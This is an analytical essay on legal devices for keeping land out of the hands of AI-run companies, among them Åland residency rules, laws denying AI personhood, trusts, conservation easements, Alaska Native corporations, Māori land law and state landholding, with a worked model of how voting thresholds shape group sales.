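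The Åland Islands, a self-governing and Swedish-speaking part of Finland, tie ownership to living there. People generally need regional citizenship to own land. They have it from birth if either parent does, and a Finnish citizen can apply after five years on the islands with an adequate knowledge of Swedish. Those who live elsewhere for more than five years lose it, according to Åland Living's *The Right of Domicile*. The rule therefore keeps land among residents better than one based on descent, which lets an owner's family live abroad for generations. (Software would manage the Swedish but could not become a Finnish citizen.)

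Åland's rule is still in force, with exceptions. The islands' government can grant permits to people without regional citizenship, according to Nordic Co-operation's *Åland regional citizenship*. Åland Living says buyers can usually own shares in a housing company without a permit, but normally need regional citizenship for a plot larger than 4,000 square metres.

Companies need permission too. In March 2025 the Government of Åland (2025) let a company buy land on condition that it had its seat on the islands and used the land for an approved purpose. At least two thirds of its board members had to have regional citizenship or have lived on the islands for at least the past five years, and those members needed a real connection to the company. This last condition is aimed at boards of local people who only lend their names, and it comes closer than any of the other rules to regulating who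 actually runs the buyer.

### Laws against AI ownership

Several American states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, so an AI system can't hold title to land there in its own name. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws treat AI much as they treat animals, rivers and other things that somebody might ask a court to recognise as persons.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further and forbid AI systems to own property, marry or hold a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to hold a human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind." The bill was still in a committee of the Ohio House in April 2026 (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*).

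The laws already in force don't stop a company run by AI from buying land, because the company itself is the legal buyer. The Ohio bill would stop a company from making an AI system its chief executive, but it would probably not stop human directors from approving every purchase the software recommends. It would be hard to prove that the directors had stopped thinking for themselves.

Some companies might not need human directors. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that puts software in control, and then leave the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. Ohio's bar on AI leadership is aimed at arrangements like this, but if no other state had such a bar, founders could form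 their company elsewhere.

Stricter tests of ownership would not solve the problem either. If a state copied the Northern Marianas' rule for companies and required every director and shareholder to be human, Meta could not pass, because other companies and investment funds own many of its shares. But a private company owned by three people could pass, even if software made all its decisions and the company covered the county with servers.

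A rule about what happens on the land would be harder to evade. In 1982 Nebraska's voters barred most companies from owning farmland, but exempted family companies if at least one family member lived on the farm or did its daily work and management. An AI-run company could not meet that test by appointing a compliant board. However, a federal appeals court struck the law down in 2006 because it favoured Nebraska's residents over people from other states. Congress could remove that obstacle by authorising such laws, much as it approved the Northern Marianas' land rule when the islands joined the United States.

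## Would trusts or collective ownership hold better?

An ordinary trust would do little to keep land in human hands, because trustees can usually sell it and may get into trouble with the beneficiaries if they don't. Restrictions on the land itself have held better, and so has ownership by groups that must vote on a sale. But few of these arrangements have faced offers as high as AI companies might make, and a group that votes to sell can lose all its land at once.

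### Why trustees sell

Suppose the family puts its acre in a trust for the children. The parents transfer the title to two trustees, who become the legal owners but have to manage it for the children's benefit, on terms the parents write. A child who needs cash can no longer sell the acre in a hurry.

The trustees can still generally sell the land in England and the United States, unless the trust's terms say otherwise, and American trustees normally have to spread a trust's money over several investments. Trustees who refused the company's offer of $1 million might have to explain to a court why keeping the garden had cost the children about $49,000 a year. After a sale, the trust continues with $1 million in place of the acre, just as English family settlements continued with money in place of land after 1882.

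The parents could forbid a sale in the trust's terms, but courts sometimes override such instructions. The newspaper owner Joseph Pulitzer told his trustees never to sell their shares in the company that published the *New York World*. By 1931 the paper was losing money, and a New York court let them sell because it thought Pulitzer had mainly wanted to provide for his family.

A high price may be a weaker reason for a court to step in than heavy losses. Beryl Buck left oil shares to a charitable trust for Marin County, a rich part of California, and their value rose from about $10 million to more than $300 million. The foundation in charge asked to spend some of the money in poorer places nearby, but a court refused in 1986. Buck's gift was for a place, while Pulitzer's trust was for his heirs. Parents who want the acre to stay a garden would therefore do better to make the garden the purpose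 of the trust, and probably to make the trust a charity, because in England the beneficiaries of a family trust can end it and share out the property once they are all adults and all agree.

### Trusts that can last forever

English judges long ago limited how far ahead the dead could control property. Their rule against perpetuities roughly requires a trust's property to pass to its final owners within 21 years of the death of someone who was alive when the trust began. South Dakota abolished the rule in 1983 and Delaware dropped it for most property in 1995. More than half of American states now allow trusts that last forever or for several centuries.

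The main reason was tax. Since 1986, a long-lasting trust has let rich families pass on a limited amount of wealth, and all its later growth, without paying federal tax each time a generation dies. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had dropped the rule.

Most of these laws do little to keep land from being sold. South Dakota lets a trust last forever as long as someone has the power to sell what it owns, and a trustee with an ordinary power of sale is enough. Delaware still has a 110-year limit for trusts that hold land directly. A family can avoid that limit by putting the land in a company and giving the trust the company's shares, but the company can then sell the land.

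### The easement on Mervin Raudabaugh's farm

A conservation easement stays with the land when the owner changes. Mervin Raudabaugh, a farmer in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, turned down about $15.7 million from data-centre developers for his 261 acres, or $60,000 an acre. According to BGR's *Pennsylvania Farmer Turns Down Nearly $16 Million Offer From Data Center Developers*, he sold an easement for $1.9 million instead. He still owns the land and can sell it, but he and any later owner can use it only for agriculture.

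He gave up less than the full $13.8 million difference because he kept the farm, which the developers would have taken. If land restricted to farming sells for $8,000 an acre there, which is a guess, his farm is still worth about $2.1 million and the decision cost him about $11.7 million.

The money came from Silver Spring Township, where voters agreed in 2013 to spend part of the local income tax on preserving land. Sullivan (2026) reports that this costs the average household about $120 a year. The township paid about $7,200 an acre for the easement, which was the full appraised value plus a bonus of $2,500, so the appraisal must have been about $4,700 an acre.

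Appraisers usually value an easement by how much it lowers the land's market price. If they had used the developers' $60,000 and the guess of $8,000 for restricted farmland, the easement would have cost $52,000 an acre. A township of 8,000 households paying $120 each raises $960,000 a year, enough to pay for Raudabaugh's easement in two years. At $52,000 an acre, paying for an easement on the same farm would take 14 years. Pennsylvania recently announced it was spending $9.1 million on the development rights to 2,565 acres, about $3,550 an acre. At $52,000 an acre, that money would protect only 175 acres.

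So governments can protect a lot of land with easements before buyers want it, but very little afterwards unless the owners are as determined as Raudabaugh. His mother died in the barn where the family milked its cows, and two warehouses now stand on the farm where he was born. He told Sullivan that developers had "hounded the living daylights out of me". Estate agents kept calling even after the easement was in place.

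An easement also limits how an owner can use the land, not who can own it. An AI company could buy the farm and have robots grow corn there. It would have little reason to outbid human farmers, though, unless its robots farmed more cheaply or it expected to get rid of the easement.

The Lancaster Farmland Trust's *Farms Protected in 2025* describes the trust's farms as "protected forever". The trust holds the easement on the family's farm, so it can sue a later owner for building on the land. But a court can end an easement whose purpose has become impossible, and a government can take the land by eminent domain. The trust could also run out of money for lawsuits. An AI company willing to pay $52,000 an acre to remove the restriction would have $13.6 million at stake on this farm alone, and few small charities could afford a long case against it.

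### Land the National Trust cannot sell

The National Trust, a charity that looks after countryside and historic houses, owns around 250,000 hectares, or about 1.5 per cent of England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Under an Act of 1907, it has an unusual power to declare its land inalienable, which Aberystwyth University's *The National Trust* explains means it can't then sell the land. The Trust can't reverse the declaration, but it can let the land, and many of its farms have tenants.

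This deals with the trustee's problem directly. However much an AI company offers, the people running the Trust have no power to accept.

Governments can still take National Trust land, but it is harder than taking other land. *National Trust land*, a section of the Acquisition of Land Act 1981, requires a compulsory purchase order to go through a special procedure in Parliament if the Trust objects. Another law, *Compulsory purchase of land*, stops the government from taking such land for forestry. Parliament could repeal these protections, but it would have to do so in public and against an organisation with millions of members.

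The drawback is that the Trust has to own the land first. Donors gave it much of what it has, often when large houses were expensive to run and hard to sell. Few owners would give away an acre that could fetch $1 million.

### Alaska's unsaleable shares

In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations with Native shareholders. More than 200 village corporations and 12 regional corporations received land. Members received shares instead of separate plots, so the settlement avoided the individual titles through which many Native Americans had lost their land.

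For the first 20 years, nobody could sell the shares. *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016) describes how Native leaders persuaded Congress to extend the restriction before it expired. Each corporation's shareholders can now vote to lift it, but none had done so by 2016.

The U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) forbids members to sell or pledge their shares, and creditors can't seize them. Members can give shares to their children and certain other relatives. Someone who is neither Native nor descended from a Native can inherit shares but can't vote with them.

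The U.S. Code's *Title 43* requires a majority of all the votes in the corporation to lift the restriction, or up to two thirds if the corporation has chosen a higher threshold. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting against. If holders of 60 per cent of the votes take part, more than five in six of those votes must be in favour. The board can propose lifting the restriction only once every five years, and shareholders can force a vote by petition only once every two.

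The restriction hurts members who need money. According to an objection in the Reagan Library's files, members had been promised the right to sell at a fair value from 1991, and the new law took that right away indefinitely unless they voted to restore it. The U.S. Code partly addresses this by letting members who vote to lift the restriction and lose ask the corporation to buy their shares, if the other shareholders agree.

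Congress also dealt with tax and debt, through which many holders of individual allotments had lost their land. *ANCSA at 35* (2007) credits the 1988 law with helping to keep undeveloped land in Native ownership. Governments can't tax such land and creditors can't take it. But a corporation loses this protection for any land it develops or leases to outsiders, so leasing a site to an AI company would expose that site to taxes and creditors.

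None of this stops a corporation from selling the land itself. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, state and federal officials used settlement money to buy land and easements along the damaged coast. The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill Trustee Council's *Large Parcels* lists deals covering about 580,000 acres for nearly $400 million, or less than $700 an acre. Most of the sellers were Native corporations, which usually needed the support of two thirds of their shareholders and got between 81 and 88 per cent.

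*Habitat Protection* (Fries, 2009) reports that the buyers approached 90 owners of large tracts and that 32 were interested. The record is unusual in counting the owners who were asked as well as those who sold, though the buyers offered at most fair market value. The Tatitlek Corporation sold about 34,000 acres outright but put only easements on another 38,000, so that its shareholders could keep Bligh Island, which mattered to their culture and food supply.

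These votes were easier to win than a vote on a data centre would be. The buyers wanted to prevent logging, and most of the deals let people keep hunting and fishing. The total is also only 1.3 per cent of the corporations' 44 million acres, even counting the easements and the other sellers. Still, although restricted shares prevent outsiders from taking over a corporation, its members can agree to sell its land.

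### Māori land since 1993

In the nineteenth century, the predecessor of New Zealand's Māori Land Court helped buyers break up Māori land. *Māori Land Law in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) explains that the law has placed strong limits on sale since *Te Ture Whenua Maori Act 1993*. The Act aims to keep land with its owners, their wider families and their descendants, while helping them to use and develop it.

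According to Community Law's *Alienation*, owners who want to sell or give away a jointly owned block need the consent of 75 per cent of the owners or of the ownership interests. They must also offer it first to a preferred group, such as relatives and other members of the kin group, and then get the court's approval. The first offer would not help much in an AI boom, because relatives could rarely match an AI company's price.

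Leasing the land is easier than selling it. According to EstatePass, an exam-preparation site, a long lease, meaning one of more than 52 years, needs only 50 per cent agreement. Where owners have defined shares, the site says, votes are weighted by share, so a family with just over a quarter of a block can prevent a sale on its own.

The Act covers about 1.4 million hectares, roughly 5 per cent of the country, according to Tupu.nz's *What is Māori land*. Land that the Crown returns to settle old claims is usually not covered by the Act. Much Māori land is steep or remote, so its owners have probably received few offers high enough to test the 75 per cent rule.

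Parliament can change that rule by an ordinary majority, and it has weakened protections for Māori land before. A 1953 Act let the court have an official dispose of land it considered unproductive. In 1967 Parliament converted blocks with four or fewer owners to ordinary title, whether or not the owners wanted it. In 2003, when judges ruled that Māori might still have customary title to parts of the foreshore and seabed, the government announced within days that it would take away the courts' power to recognise such title, and Parliament did so the following year.

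A less obvious change can be to how votes are counted. The *June 2016 Māori Law Review* (2016) describes a bill that kept the required majorities for serious steps such as sale, but lowered many others by counting only "participating owners". Parliament never passed it. Another proposal, New Zealand Legislation's *Te Ture Whenua Māori Bill*, would replace the 1993 Act because large areas are "under-performing" for their owners. This complaint is plausible, since holders of American trust plots have similar trouble borrowing, though the bill's sponsor has an interest in making it.

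### Community land trusts

A community land trust is a non-profit organisation that owns land permanently and sells or rents the homes on it. The United States has around 300. A family that buys a home leases the land under it, usually for 99 years, and agrees to a formula that limits the resale price.

Suppose the formula gives sellers a quarter of any rise in value. If the house and its land become $400,000 more valuable, a family that sells gets $100,000 of that, and the next family pays $300,000 less than the market price. The homeowners can't sell the land to an AI company because they don't own it.

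A land trust might still sell its land. In a typical American land trust, residents elect a third of the board, other local members elect another third, and the rest represent the wider public. Selling land often requires a large majority of the board and a vote of the members. But the trust's purpose is usually to provide cheap homes, and $10 million for ten acres could pay for many more homes elsewhere, so a board that cared only about housing would have good reason to accept the offer.

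Debt can be a more immediate danger. New Communities, widely regarded as the first American community land trust, began in 1969 as a cooperative of Black farmers with about 5,700 acres in Georgia. After years of drought and a struggle to get federal emergency loans, it lost the land to foreclosure in 1985.

### The state as landlord

Singapore's government owns roughly 90 per cent of the country's land. It expropriated much of this land under a 1966 law that let it pay less than the market price. It now sells leases, commonly of 99 years for housing and no more than 30 for factories.

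At the ordinary rates used earlier, the first 99 years of rent make up about 85 per cent of a site's value. The state can therefore collect most of the full price and still get the land back. It took land back at the end of 2020, when the leases on 191 houses in the Geylang district ran out and the owners had to leave without compensation.

A government that owns the land can also refuse good tenants. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for power and land, and approved only a limited number after lifting the pause in 2022.

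Britain, by contrast, has mostly sold public land. In *The New Enclosure* (2018), Christophers estimated that the British state had sold about 2 million hectares since 1979, or a tenth of the country, including land that went with privatised companies and council houses. No law prevented these sales, and successive governments wanted the money or thought private owners would use the land better.

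The United States gave away or sold most of its public land in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but since 1976 federal policy has generally been to keep the rest. In June 2025 Senator Mike Lee proposed requiring the government to sell 2 to 3 million acres in western states. Within weeks he withdrew the plan, after hunters, hikers and members of his own party objected.

Leasing federal land to AI companies has met much less resistance. In January 2025 President Biden told the defence and energy departments to find sites that companies could lease for AI data centres. President Trump revoked that order in July but kept the idea of leasing federal sites. The energy department had listed 16 possible sites in April, and in July it chose four, at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. In October the Air Force offered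 to lease about 3,100 acres on five bases. The government would keep title to the land in each case, and the areas are tiny compared with the 28 per cent of the country it owns.

State ownership is only as reliable as the government, which can lease out or sell a huge area with one law. Voters were able to stop Lee's plan because politicians needed their support. If AI companies came to pay most of the taxes, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, governments might listen to residents less.

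### Which of 1,000 members decides?

Suppose 1,000 people own a tract of land in equal shares and need 750 votes to sell it. Each member votes to sell if the payment per member is at least his or her reservation price. The sale therefore passes once the offer reaches the 750th-lowest reservation price, however much the other 250 members want.

To put numbers on this, let member n in the line have a reservation price of

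$20,000 × 1,000 / (1,000 − n)

Member 500 would sell for $40,000 and member 750 for $80,000. Member 1,000 would not sell at any price. The spread is invented to reflect the likely case, where most people want moderately more than the going rate and a few want far more. The last column of the table assumes the offer starts at $20,000 and rises by 10 per cent a year.

| Votes needed | Who decides | Offer per member | When the sale passes |
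|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | Member 501 | $40,000 | After about 7 years |
| 75% | Member 750 | $80,000 | After about 15 years |
| 90% | Member 900 | $200,000 | After about 24 years |
| 99% | Member 990 | $2 million | After about 48 years |
| All | Member 1,000 | None is enough | Never |

If the same people owned separate plots, about 750 of them would have sold by the time the offer reached $79,000, while the group would still have all its land. At $80,000 the group would sell everything, including the land of the 250 people who voted against, whereas 250 separate owners would still have their plots. Group ownership with a 75 per cent rule therefore keeps more land below $80,000 and less at or above that price.

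The buyer could pay extra only to the members whose votes it still needs. At $60,000 a member, 667 people vote for the sale, which is 83 too few. Raising the offer to $80,000 for all 1,000 members would cost another $20 million, while paying 83 people just enough extra to change their minds would cost about $760,000. Many groups would forbid such payments, and the buyer would have to know how much each person would accept, but software that had dealt with thousands of landowners might estimate this quite well.

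If members can sell their shares, the buyer can do better still. It could buy 667 shares at $60,000 and 83 more at up to $80,000 each, for less than $47 million in all. With 750 votes, it could approve a sale of the land to itself at a low price, unless a court stopped it. Alaska's ban on selling shares prevents this.

The group could also pay its least attached members to leave, but that wouldn't necessarily make its land more expensive to buy. Suppose it spends $5 million buying out the first 200 in line at $25,000 each. A sale then needs 600 of the remaining 800 votes, so the member who was originally 800th in line decides, and the offer has to reach $100,000 a member. But the buyer now has only 800 people to pay, so the total is still $80 million.

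If the group instead gives those 200 places to people who would refuse anything below $400,000, the buyer's bill rises from $80 million to $400 million. The group again has 1,000 members and needs 750 votes, but the original member 950 now casts the deciding vote, so the buyer must offer every member $400,000. Who joins a group, and whether members' children share their attachment to the land, can matter more than the exact majority required.

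A buyer may pay much less to change the rule than to meet it. If a simple majority can amend the 75 per cent rule, the buyer needs to win over only 501 members, and $40,000 is enough. Counting only those who vote also makes a sale easier. If 400 members never vote, a rule that requires 750 of all 1,000 members blocks the sale at any price, but a rule that requires 75 per cent of those voting lets it pass at $80,000, provided the 600 voters are typical of the group.

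A buyer can also keep asking for a vote, since it has to win only one. Suppose each vote has a 5 per cent chance of passing. With a vote every year, the chance that at least one passes within 50 years is 92 per cent. An Alaska Native board may propose lifting the restriction on shares only once every five years, and at that rate the chance is 40 per cent.

### Comparing the devices

| Device | Who must consent to a sale | Who can change the rule | Leasing | Cost to the holders |
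|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary family trust | The trustees | A court, or sometimes all the beneficiaries | Usually allowed | Fees and loss of direct control |
| Conservation easement | The owner, but the limit on use stays | A court, or a government that takes the land | Only for permitted uses | The land's value for building |
| Inalienable National Trust land | Nobody can consent | Parliament | Allowed | No money from sales |
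| Alaska Native corporation | The board, and usually two thirds of shareholders for large sales | Congress; shareholders can lift the limit on selling shares | Allowed, but exposes the land to tax and creditors | Members can't sell their shares |
| Māori freehold land | 75% of owners or interests, then the court | Parliament | Allowed, with 50% consent for long leases | Harder borrowing and slow decisions |
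| Community land trust | Usually the board and the members | Usually the board and the members | The normal method | Homeowners give up much of the gain |
| State land, as in Singapore | The government | The legislature | The normal method | Leaseholders lose the site when the lease ends |

Owners can combine some of these protections. If a group of 1,000 members also put an easement on its land, a buyer who won the vote would still have to remove the easement before building. If each protection independently had a 30 per cent chance of failing within a century, the chance of losing both would be 9 per cent. In practice they would probably fail together more often, because a very high price would tempt the members to sell and also give the legislature a reason to weaken easements.
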